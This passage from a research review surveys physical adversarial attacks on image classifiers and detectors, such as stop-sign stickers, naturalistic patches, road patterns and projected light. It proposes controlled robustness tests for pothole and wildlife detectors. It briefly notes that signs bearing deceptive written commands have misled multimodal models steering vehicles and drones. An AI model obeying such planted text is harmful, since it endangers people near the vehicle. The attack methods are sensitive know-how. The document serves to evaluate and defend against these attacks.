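Here x is the object's original appearance and t is one way the camera might record it, drawn at random from a chosen range T. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to y*, the wrong label the attacker wants, for that view. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view. LAB is a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equal to people, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises visible changes. E is the average over all the views in T. In practice, the program draws a new batch of views at each step and follows the average of their gradients.

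Taking the logarithm makes the method select patterns that work moderately well everywhere. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at two others, while a second pattern gives it 0.5 at all three. Without the colour term, the average log probability is −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.69 for the second, so the method selects the second.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour the surfaces of a 3D-printed turtle and baseball, to try to make Inception v3 classify the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object from many angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, a baseball in 10 and something else in 31. It classified prints with normal colours correctly every time.

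The method does not guarantee that an object will fool the classifier from views outside the range T, and a wider range generally requires a more visible pattern. For the turtle, T included every rotation and brightness from half to double, but the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest. A car that films a pothole from 20 metres down to 5 covers a fourfold range. A camera trap is probably an easier target in this respect, because it stays still and an attacker can choose how far away to put an object. This is an inference from an experiment with a plastic turtle and a general image classifier.

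### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They also optimised one pattern over many views, but they included real photographs of signs from different distances and angles because simulated views might miss some physical effects. They used a mask to confine the changes to chosen areas of the sign, and shaped it to look like graffiti or abstract art so that people would ignore the changes. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

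Their main target was a small classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of American road sign, which was right on 91% of its test images. They wanted it to label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45". In the laboratory, the abstract stickers achieved this in 100% of images, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour while recording on a phone, and the stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The classifier had labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

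These percentages are attack success rates, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), reports success in 15 of 15 photographs and 28 of 33 frames. Frames from the same drive show the same sign in the same light, so 33 frames are much weaker evidence than 33 separate drives would be.

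The classifier's confidence in its wrong answers was also low, ranging from 0.37 to 0.79 for "Speed Limit 45" in the 15 laboratory photographs. Only five answers reached 0.7, the cut-off that one team used in the road-damage competition described earlier. With that cut-off, the classifier would have given no answer for most of the photographs. The stickers would still have kept a system from detecting the stop sign, but they would usually have failed to make it report a false one.

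Stickers that looked like graffiti lettering worked in 10 of the 15 laboratory photographs. Abstract stickers designed for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, worked in 12 of 15 photographs and 28 of 32 frames. A single sticker made Inception v3 classify a microwave oven as a phone in 9 of 10 views.

In all the road-sign tests, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in about 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second. No one crops the images from a car's camera by hand, and this difference became the main point of a dispute.

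### Whether detectors were fooled

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks would fail against a moving camera because each attack works only over a small range of distances. They altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, a YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%.

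That comparison is weak by itself because the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres. A better measure is the detection rate for signs where the attack had worked on the digital image file. The detector found 32% of these at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres, so the greater distance undid most of the attacks. But the coarser FGSM patterns designed against a classifier hid more signs from the detector at 1.5 metres than at 0.5.

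Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards them. The detector rarely made a mistake, though in two frames it called one altered sign a sports ball. They reasoned that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames.

After the sticker results appeared, the same group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the stickered signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the image had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly each time. It also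 uses the surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

These are good reasons to think detectors are harder to fool. But the stickers had been optimised against a different model, so the result could equally mean that the attack failed to transfer. Testing which explanation was right required a pattern designed to fool a detector.

Three of the same researchers did so within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised whole stop signs against Faster R-CNN using frames from many videos. Only their most extreme pattern worked reliably when printed, and its success depended on brightness and background. Against trees, the detector found the brighter version of this sign in 1 of 35 frames and an ordinary sign in 29 of 35. It found the darker version in 12 of 42 frames and an ordinary sign in all 42. Against the sky, the pattern had no visible effect: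 the detector found the brighter version in 22 of 65 frames and an ordinary sign in 20 of 61. The ordinary signs were smaller, at 20 inches against 30, so signs of equal size might have shown some effect against the sky and an even larger one against the trees.

The same study supports the argument about fine patterns. Faint changes optimised for a single image hid the sign in all ten test files, but the detector found all ten signs after the researchers halved the resolution and restored it. The researchers also pasted a bold pattern designed for many views into 110 images. After the same resizing, the detector found only 8 signs. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

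In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) redesigned their original sticker attack to target YOLO v2, which predicts 1,805 boxes for each image. Their program lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any box while moving and rotating the sign at random. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because they had found that speckled patterns lost their effect with distance. The table gives the share of video frames, filmed from up to 30 feet away, in which the detector missed the sign. The Faster R-CNN rows show how well the attack transferred to a detector it wasn't designed for.

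| Detector | Altered area | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Whole sign | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Whole sign | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The study doesn't report how often the detectors missed an ordinary sign under the same conditions, so some of these misses may not be due to the attack. A less developed attack aimed to make the detector report signs that weren't there. Stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

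Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, provided the missing comparison by mounting an ordinary stop sign next to each altered one. They drove towards each pair across a car park at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame. It found one of the three altered signs in 1 of 405 frames and never found the other two, in 445 and 367 frames. Hiding a stop sign was easier than making the detector report a chosen object. One altered sign was designed to be detected as a person, but the detector reported a person in 190 frames and nothing in 214.

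The ShapeShifter signs were conspicuous, and fainter versions did much worse indoors. The signs also transferred poorly to other detectors. The researchers ran seven of these on 15 photographs of the sign that had gone completely undetected in the last drive. Six detectors found the sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12.

By 2019, attacks covered a wider range of views. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and appearing attacks from 1 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the appearing attack, they put one pattern inside another, so that one worked from far away and the other close up. Outdoors, success rates exceeded 60% against YOLO v3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN. Against detectors they had not designed the patterns for, the highest outdoor rate was 72%.

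These results contradicted the claim that no physical pattern could fool a detector over many distances. They also supported part of the objection, because the patterns had to be large, bold and designed for the specific detector. An attacker who doesn't know which model a council's supplier uses would be much less likely to succeed.

### Animal-like patches and plain squares

Bold abstract patterns look suspicious, so some researchers have used image generators to make patches that resemble ordinary things. A generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker optimises those numbers instead of the pixels, which keeps the patch natural-looking and avoids fine speckle that cameras fail to capture. Stephen Casper and colleagues used this approach against ImageNet classifiers and printed some of the resulting patches, including animal-like ones.

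*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested such patches on a small robotic car with its own camera and computer. The researchers trained a YOLOv5 detector on images that matched the camera, then generated patches starting from a peacock, a dog and a bear. They stuck each printed patch on a stop sign in three sizes and three positions, and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds at each of five distances. They also tried plain white and black squares. The table shows some of the average changes in confidence.

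| Distance | Patch size | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Animal-like patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | Small | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| 0.30 m | Medium | 0.78 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.34 |
| 0.30 m | Large | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.60 m | Large | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | Large | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

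At 0.30 metres, a large plain white square produced most of the drop that the optimised patches did, simply by covering part of the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square worked better than any of the animals. The optimised design made the clearest difference for small patches at close range, where plain squares had no effect. Few of the earlier sign experiments included a plain sticker of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from the pattern.

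A detector can also lose confidence in a sign without missing it. The strongest patch lowered average confidence from 0.78 to 0.42. At 0.42, a program that discards boxes below 0.7 would miss the sign, but one with a cut-off of 0.25 would keep it. The large white square would also hide the sign at the 0.7 cut-off.

The patches lost nearly all their effect within a metre, but the setup was small, so the share of the image that a patch filled is more informative than its distance from the camera. At 0.30 metres, the large patch filled about 14% of the image. The averages combine the three positions, although D'Urso and colleagues report that position made a difference.

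Poor transfer may be becoming less of an obstacle. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then pasted it into images for a third detector, SSD. SSD's mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across all object classes, was 52.07% with a plain white patch and 32.08% with the optimised one. The researchers also printed the patch and filmed it indoors and outdoors, but they present only example pictures from those tests, without success rates, so the evidence that the patch transfers is digital.

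### Patterns on the road surface

The research closest to pothole detection concerns lane keeping, which also relies on marks on the ground. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Takami Sato and colleagues designed a road patch that resembled patches of dirt to mislead OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time and took less than a second on average. The researchers studied the risk of a crash in simulation and by feeding the attack's effects into a real car's software, so the success rate and timing don't come from cars driving over a full-size patch. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which road markings led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane towards oncoming traffic.

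These results make it plausible that a flat pattern on tarmac could affect a pothole detector, but lane keeping has features that make it easier to attack. Lane-keeping software estimates a line over many metres of road, so a long patch can influence much of its input. A small steering error also moves the car, which changes the next picture and can make the error grow. A detector in an inspection vehicle doesn't steer, and it only needs to recognise damage at one spot.

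The viewing angle is a bigger problem on the road than on a sign. If a camera 1.5 metres above the ground takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a one-metre-square sheet on the road would appear about 111 pixels wide and 34 high at 5 metres. It would be 55 by 8 at 10 metres and 28 by 2 at 20 metres. At 20 metres, each row of pixels averages half a metre of road, which would wipe out most patterns. Even at 5 metres, the sheet would fill under 1% of a square picture, compared with 14% for the large patch on the robotic car. However, the pothole shrinks in the same way, so the detector may also have to rely on the closest frames.

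Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the software combines frames. Suppose a car records a pothole in 30 frames and a pattern hides it in 72.5% of them, the rate for the whole-sign attack on YOLO v2 outdoors. If the frames were independent, the pothole would go undetected in all 30 about once in 15,000 passes, so software that needs only one detection would almost always record it. Software that requires detection in a majority of frames would miss it about 99% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works at one distance usually works in the next frame too, so the two miss rates would be closer together. An appearing attack instead benefits from software that accepts a single detection.

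*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that the stop sign stickers take far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over. Similarly, someone who wants to hide a pothole on inspection day could park on it or fill it with loose gravel. Someone who wants a false report could try painting a dark shape that also looks like a pothole to people. Optimised patterns would be worth the effort mainly if the attacker needed the road to look normal to an inspector while the software misclassified it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this on a pothole detector.

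### Misleading words

Written words can fool models that connect pictures with language, without any optimisation. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from the internet, which often repeat words visible in the picture, so a written word can pull a picture's embedding towards that word's meaning. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple, which it identified with 85.6% confidence. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on the apple, CLIP labelled it an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

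Newer models still make this mistake. For *SCAM*, Justus Westerhoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs showing hundreds of kinds of object with misleading handwritten words. The words substantially reduced the accuracy of models like CLIP and also misled multimodal models, many of which use a CLIP-like component to process the picture. Models with a larger language component were more resistant. Text that the researchers added digitally had much the same effect as real handwriting, a similarity that is rare among attacks in this field.

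Words, like bold patterns, remain effective when photographed because letters are large, uniform shapes with strong contrast. They work as long as the model can read them, and the attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights.

Text in a scene can contain instructions as well as the names of objects. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) used signs with deceptive commands to mislead multimodal models that control vehicles and drones, and included a test on a real robotic vehicle. A similar sign in front of a camera trap could affect a system that uses a multimodal model to describe each picture.

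None of these studies tested species identification. A person who photographs a mushroom next to a note reading "chanterelle" can see the note and would probably discount it. A wrong plant label in a nursery or garden is riskier because the person may not know it is wrong. Reading the label is often useful, since most labels are correct. But if a multimodal model simply repeats the label, the user may mistake its answer for independent confirmation.

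## Simulated scene changes

Printed tests are slow because someone has to print a pattern, attach it and film it, then repeat the work for every change of distance, light or design. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) point out that such tests are usually too small for statistical conclusions, and that differences in printers, angles and lighting make their results hard to compare. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), most real-world evidence for patches is still limited and qualitative.

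Many researchers simulate changes to a scene on a computer. They paste a leaf or a sticker into a photograph, or build a three-dimensional scene and render it from a virtual camera. A program can then try the leaf in a thousand positions while everything else stays the same. Strictly, these are digital attacks, but the researchers allow only changes that someone could make to the real scene, so the results are more relevant to physical attacks than results from experiments that alter every pixel.

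### Leaves and snow on traffic signs

Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pasted images of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American road signs. They targeted LISA-CNN, a small sign classifier of the kind Eykholt and colleagues had fooled with stickers. For each sign and leaf, a program tried a grid of positions, eight rotations, and sizes from a tenth to half of the sign's area, then kept the placement that produced the most confident wrong label.

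The leaves changed the label in 10 of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign. All three leaves changed the label of the "turn right", "pedestrian crossing" and "merge" signs, only the maple leaf changed that of the stop sign, and none changed that of the yield sign. The classifier's confidence in the wrong labels ranged from 38% to 97%.

For *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), the same researchers used three commercial image generators to make nine pictures of snow patches, then pasted them onto five signs from Google Street View. LISA-CNN had labelled all five signs correctly, with confidence between 68% and 95%. The patches changed the label in 43 of the 45 combinations of patch and sign, and both exceptions involved the yield sign. Six of the nine patches caused LISA-CNN to label the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

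In both studies, every leaf and every snow patch caused the classifier to label the merge sign "pedestrian crossing", with 96–97% confidence. This suggests that the classifier's output depends more on whether the symbol is covered than on what covers it.

Neither study put a real leaf or snow on a sign. The researchers describe their attacks as black-box, but the search needs the classifier's output for every placement it tries. For the snow patches, each search took 12 to 96 minutes on a single photograph. Someone at the roadside can't query a council's software this way, and the best placement for one photograph may fail in the next frame.

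The search also makes the success rates hard to interpret. If a randomly placed leaf changed the label only 1% of the time, a search of 400 independent positions would still have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of finding one that works. So 43 successes out of 45 could come from a classifier that randomly placed snow rarely fools, or from one that almost any patch of snow would fool. Knowing how often randomly placed leaves or snow changed the label would distinguish these cases, but neither study reports it.

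An attack that uses a leaf needs no perturbation budget, because the leaf doesn't have to be faint. Drivers can see it and still read the sign, and they have no reason to suspect tampering because leaves stick to signs in autumn. Etim and Szefer call this plausible deniability. Snow is just as plausible in winter, though it may melt before the target vehicle arrives. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) applies the idea to damage, using an image generator to add cracks, corrosion, peeling paint and dirt to traffic signs.

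Researchers can also measure whether people overlook a change. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes patches of sunlight shaped like lane markings that misled lane-detection software in simulation, on a miniature road and in a real car. In a study with human participants, the missed-detection rate for these patches was 83.6%. Leaves in a pothole would probably look even more ordinary, but no one appears to have tested whether people overlook them or whether they fool a pothole detector.

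### Fitting a patch to each photograph

A sticker digitally pasted onto a sign in a photograph often looks wrong because it may face the camera when the sign is turned away, or look brightly lit when the sign is in shade. Hingun and colleagues built the REAP benchmark to correct both errors for 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs.

For each sign, their software traces the outline and finds four reference points, such as corners. From these it calculates how a flat patch on the sign would appear from the camera's position. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected mistakes. To match the lighting, the software changes each pixel value P in the patch:

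P′ = αP + β

Here β is the sign's 20th-percentile pixel value (a fifth of its values are darker), and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If a shaded sign's 80th and 20th percentiles are 0.4 and 0.1, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. White in the patch becomes 0.4 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch keeps 30% of its contrast.

To check the realism, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real printed patch. They then rendered the patch onto the photographs without one and compared these with the photographs of the real patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 28 of 255 levels. That may be acceptable for a bold pattern, but it's larger than the maximum pixel change allowed in most of the digital attacks described earlier, so the method can't show whether a faint pattern would survive.

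The researchers compared REAP with a simpler digital test of the kind common in earlier work. In that test, they put a patch on a standard drawing of each sign, rotated the drawing by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at random into a street photograph. The attacker knew the detector's weights in both tests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, counting only signs that the detector had found without the patch. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, the medium patch is 10 by 20, and the large patch is two medium patches.

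| Detector | Small, simple test | Small, REAP | Medium, simple test | Medium, REAP | Large, simple test | Large, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 72.6 | 38.4 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

Small patches lost about half their success under realistic conditions, while large ones kept most of it. The simple test also failed to predict which signs would be easiest to attack. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Leaving out the lighting correction raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

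These rates don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. This matters most for the large patch, because a plain white square produced much of the effect in the robotic-car experiment described earlier.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs whole scenes in three dimensions from ordinary photographs, attaches a patch to a surface in the reconstruction, and renders it from new positions. Yuan and Zhang tested it in seven real scenes where they had also photographed the physical patch. Overall success rates in the reconstructions showed 99.30% agreement with those in the photographs, compared with 93.54% for a method that transforms the patch and pastes it into a flat image.

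The average does not show that, in close views from a shallow angle, the flat method could predict high success for a physical patch that almost never worked. A dashboard camera sees the road at a shallow angle, so a pothole test that relied on flat pasting might make the same error. Yuan and Zhang also simulated attacks in 87 other scenes, and patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of positions.

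### Weather, distance and random noise

A fully simulated world lets researchers control the weather and the time of day as well. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the CARLA driving simulator to compare 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. Most of the attacks aimed to hide vehicles or people. For the main comparison, they rendered 7,200 images per attack, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera directions. The simulator let them test every attack under the same conditions, which is nearly impossible outdoors.

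They also included cars covered in random noise. The table shows average recall, the percentage of cars the detector found, for these cars, ordinary cars, and cars covered in ACTIVE, one of the strongest attack patterns.

| Detector | Ordinary car | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 |
| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |
| ATSS | 97.3 | 80.8 | 51.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

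Random noise alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the drop for Faster R-CNN and about four-fifths for DETR. Without the random-noise comparison, a researcher would attribute the whole drop to the optimised pattern. YOLOv5 detected almost every car regardless of its paint.

The conditions also affected the results, though not always in the same direction. When Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and distant views, ACTIVE cut YOLOv7's detection score from 93 to 41. Over the full range of conditions, it cut average precision only from 90.6 to 76.2. They conclude that earlier studies made attacks look stronger by testing them in easy conditions. But in their tests, the score of another detector, PVT, fell more over the full range (from 82.8 to 35.5) than in the easy conditions (from 89 to 51). These comparisons assume both scores are average precision, which the study doesn't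 make clear for the easier test.

Ten attacks using patterns meant to hide people had median success rates between 0% and 7% across the detectors. A poacher wearing such a pattern would therefore probably gain little against an unfamiliar detector, although the simulated scenes were towns and roads, not forests at night.

The traffic-sign results are harder to explain. Faster R-CNN found 89.1% of ordinary simulated signs and 86.1% of those with a ShapeShifter pattern, but it almost never found the altered signs when Chen and colleagues drove past real ones in a car park. The simulation used a different version of the detector, and the ShapeShifter signs had already transferred poorly to other models, so poor transfer is a likely explanation. The rendering could also have weakened the pattern. Running the original detector on the simulated images would show which explanation is right.

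### A seal detector in changed scenes

The closest published experiment on species software comes from *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which examined which parts of a picture a harbour-seal detector relied on and did not involve an attacker. The researchers trained the detector, a version of YOLO, on drone photographs from Glacier Bay in Alaska. They then used an image generator to alter 44 test photographs in which the detector had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40.

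To test the effect of the surroundings, they cut out the seals and pasted them onto 15 new backgrounds, making 660 images. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of these (6.4%). It did worst on beaches, where it failed in 31.8% of images, followed by rocky scenes (18.2%) and winter scenes (15.9%). The detector also made false detections on some backgrounds, such as labelling clouds as seals.

The low overall rate probably makes the detector look more robust than it is. The researchers left out 32 test photographs that did not meet the confidence threshold, and these might have been easier to disrupt. The cut-out seals also kept a border, about three pixels wide, of the original photograph, which may have helped the detector find them.

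The researchers then tried to replace the seals with boats. The generator produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector labelled 10 of these boats as seals. When the researchers filled the space with ice or water instead, the detector still detected a seal in 8 of the 44. The boats seem to have caused more false detections than the editing alone. But the generator filled only the area that the seal had occupied, so the boats may have kept some of the seal's outline, and real boats might cause fewer errors.

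### A proposed test for potholes

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of road-defect software. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrations.

The test would start with photographs of labelled potholes that were not in the detector's training data. RDD2022 marks potholes only with boxes, so someone would have to draw the outlines. An oval pothole fills only 79% of the box around it, so a leaf in a corner of the box might not cover any of the pothole. A program would then render one of four changes onto each photograph, matching its angle and light as in REAP.

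| Change | Error to look for | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves over part of a pothole | Missed pothole | The same leaves hiding the same area, placed at random |
| Shadow across a pothole | Missed pothole | A shadow of the same size and darkness, placed at random across the pothole |
| Sealant line on sound road | False crack | A line of the same length and width, placed at random |
| Painted marks over or beside a pothole | Missed or mislabelled pothole | The same amount of paint, placed at random |

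For the leaves, the amount of cover might rise in steps from 10% to 50% of the pothole. At each step, the researchers would record the share of potholes missed with no leaves (m₀), with leaves at random (mᵣ) and with leaves where a search had put them (mₛ). Two differences would matter:

effect of ordinary cover = mᵣ − m₀

gain from choosing the position = mₛ − mᵣ

Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 uncovered potholes, 250 when leaves are scattered over them at random, and 600 when the leaves are carefully placed. Random cover then accounts for 150 extra misses, and careful placement for another 350. If the detector missed 580 with random leaves, careful placement would add only 20. An attacker could then scatter leaves without knowing anything about the model, and natural debris would be a problem for the council even without an attack.

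A leaf position found by search may fool the classifier only because of quirks in one photograph. To check for this, researchers could choose the position on one frame of a dashcam video and count misses only on other frames of the same pothole. They could also optimise the position over many simulated views, as in expectation over transformation. Randomly placed leaves, used for comparison, should appear in the same frames, with results averaged over many placements. Repeating the test with a plain grey shape that has the leaf's outline would show whether the leaf's texture matters.

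Inspectors should also look at the altered pictures, because if they can't see a leaf-filled pothole either, the detector's failure isn't specific to the model. Researchers could report separately the cases in which most inspectors still recognise the pothole, and ask the inspectors whether anything in the picture looks deliberate.

Scoring should match the way the council uses the software, including its confidence cut-off and its rule for combining frames. The main result should be the share of potholes still unrecorded after a whole simulated pass, reported alongside the single-frame results. For sealant lines, the main result would be the number of false cracks per kilometre of sound road.

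### A proposed test for species images

A similar test for wildlife cameras could change the background, cover part of the animal or add a decoy. None of these tests would need an optimised pattern.

To test the effect of the background, a program would paste a cut-out of the animal into a photograph of a different site, keeping its size and lighting plausible. Cutting and pasting can itself cause errors, so one control would paste the cut-out back into its original photograph. If the classifier fails on that too, the editing is the cause. A second control would use other backgrounds from the same site, chosen at random. Only a larger loss of accuracy at the new site than in the controls would suggest that the model relies on familiar surroundings.

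Tests of partial cover need a realistic baseline. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) notes that partly visible animals are very common in camera-trap pictures, so a model trained on such pictures may already cope with some cover. A test could use a branch to hide 10% to 50% of the animal, first in the position that a search finds most harmful and then in a random position that hides the same area. Covering a distinctive marking might do more damage than covering the same area of plain fur, which would make the gap between the two results large.

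The decoy might be a model animal or a printed cut-out, rendered into an empty scene. The control would be a rock or log of the same size at a random position. Based on the seal experiment, a second control could be an edited scene with no object, since editing alone may leave something that the detector labels as an animal.

In a two-stage system like the one Fergus tested, the results should show which stage failed. The researchers should also count missed alerts, since a branch could prevent an alert just by lowering the model's confidence.

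### What simulation can establish

These designs would be good at measuring how sensitive a classifier is to plausible scene changes. Researchers can apply the same changes to thousands of pictures of potholes or animals and compare each altered picture with its original. Including random placement also reduces the effect of rendering faults. If every pasted leaf is slightly too sharp, the randomly placed leaves and those in chosen positions share that fault, so some of its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other.

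Comparing searched positions with random ones does not cancel out all of the rendering error. A search may exploit that error, for instance by finding positions where an unnaturally sharp leaf edge looks like the edge of intact tarmac. Success rates for searched positions therefore depend more on the rendering than success rates for random positions do.

Pasting also skips the effects of the lens and much of the camera's image processing. Exposure control, noise reduction, sharpening and compression affect a real leaf along with the road around it, but a pasted leaf is added after these steps. Real snow or a sheet of white paint could also make the camera darken the entire frame, which pasting won't reproduce. Researchers could blur, add noise to and recompress the edited pictures, but manufacturers often keep their own processing secret. Results for printed patterns need particular care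 because printing can change the pattern. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, but this figure counts even tiny differences and doesn't show how large they were.

A small physical experiment could check the rendering, as Hingun and colleagues did with their 44 pairs of photographs. Researchers could put real leaves in potholes on a closed road, photograph them and simulate the same placements. Such an experiment can easily be too small to be conclusive. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a simulated success rate of 12.1% for printed patterns seen from above, and an upper bound of 13.3% from physical tests on model cars. These results are compatible, but the paper concludes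 that its physical sample was too small to show whether the simulated and physical success rates differ.

Rare successes are hard to rule out by testing. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 21 straight failures, the rate could still be 13%, and ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100. Simulation can help by identifying the few placements worth testing that many times on a real road.

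## Experiments with light and with the camera

Researchers have tested attacks that project light onto an object and attacks that alter the camera, mostly on traffic signs, street scenes and household objects. Unlike a sticker or a leaf, which stays on the object where an inspector may find it, projected light disappears when the attacker switches it off. A change to the camera leaves the road or the animal untouched.

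### Projected light

A projector adds light to a scene, which changes the colours the camera records. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, tested a classifier that sorted low-resolution pictures into ten classes. They projected a small coloured square onto a printed picture of a horse, and a search program chose the square's position and colour using the classifier's response to each attempt. The classifier's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car, the probability of the correct label fell from 89% to 43%, and the classifier labelled the car a truck.

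The researchers then tested one toy from each of the ten classes and compared the optimised square with plain white light and a randomly placed square. The table gives the average probability of the correct label.

| Toy | Room light | White light | Random square | Optimised square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
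| Dog | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Car, bird, horse and ship | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For most of the toys, plain white light disrupted classification about as much as the optimised square. The last column understates the effect of the best squares because it averages every attempt in the search, including poor early ones, but most of the effect still seems to come from the extra light. The second toy car was a different toy from the first, and no light affected its classification, so the results may depend heavily on the particular object. The camera, projector and toy stayed in fixed positions, and the classifier was sensitive to a toy's distance and orientation even without the projector.

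A projector can only add light, so it might hide a pothole by lighting up the shadow inside it. To create a false pothole, it would have to light the surrounding road and leave a dark patch, which would be feasible only at night. Nobody seems to have tested either attack.

### Infrared light

Silicon camera sensors respond to wavelengths of up to about 1,000 nanometres, while human vision ends at around 760. Infrared light distorts colours, so manufacturers often put a filter over the sensor to block it. Some leave the filter out, especially when the camera has to work at night. The colour filters over the pixels let infrared through, so a camera without the infrared filter records it as red, purple or magenta.

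Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used this to project blocky patterns onto traffic signs that a camera records and people can't see. They modelled the effect of the lamp on each colour value in the picture as

V′ = V + ρ · R

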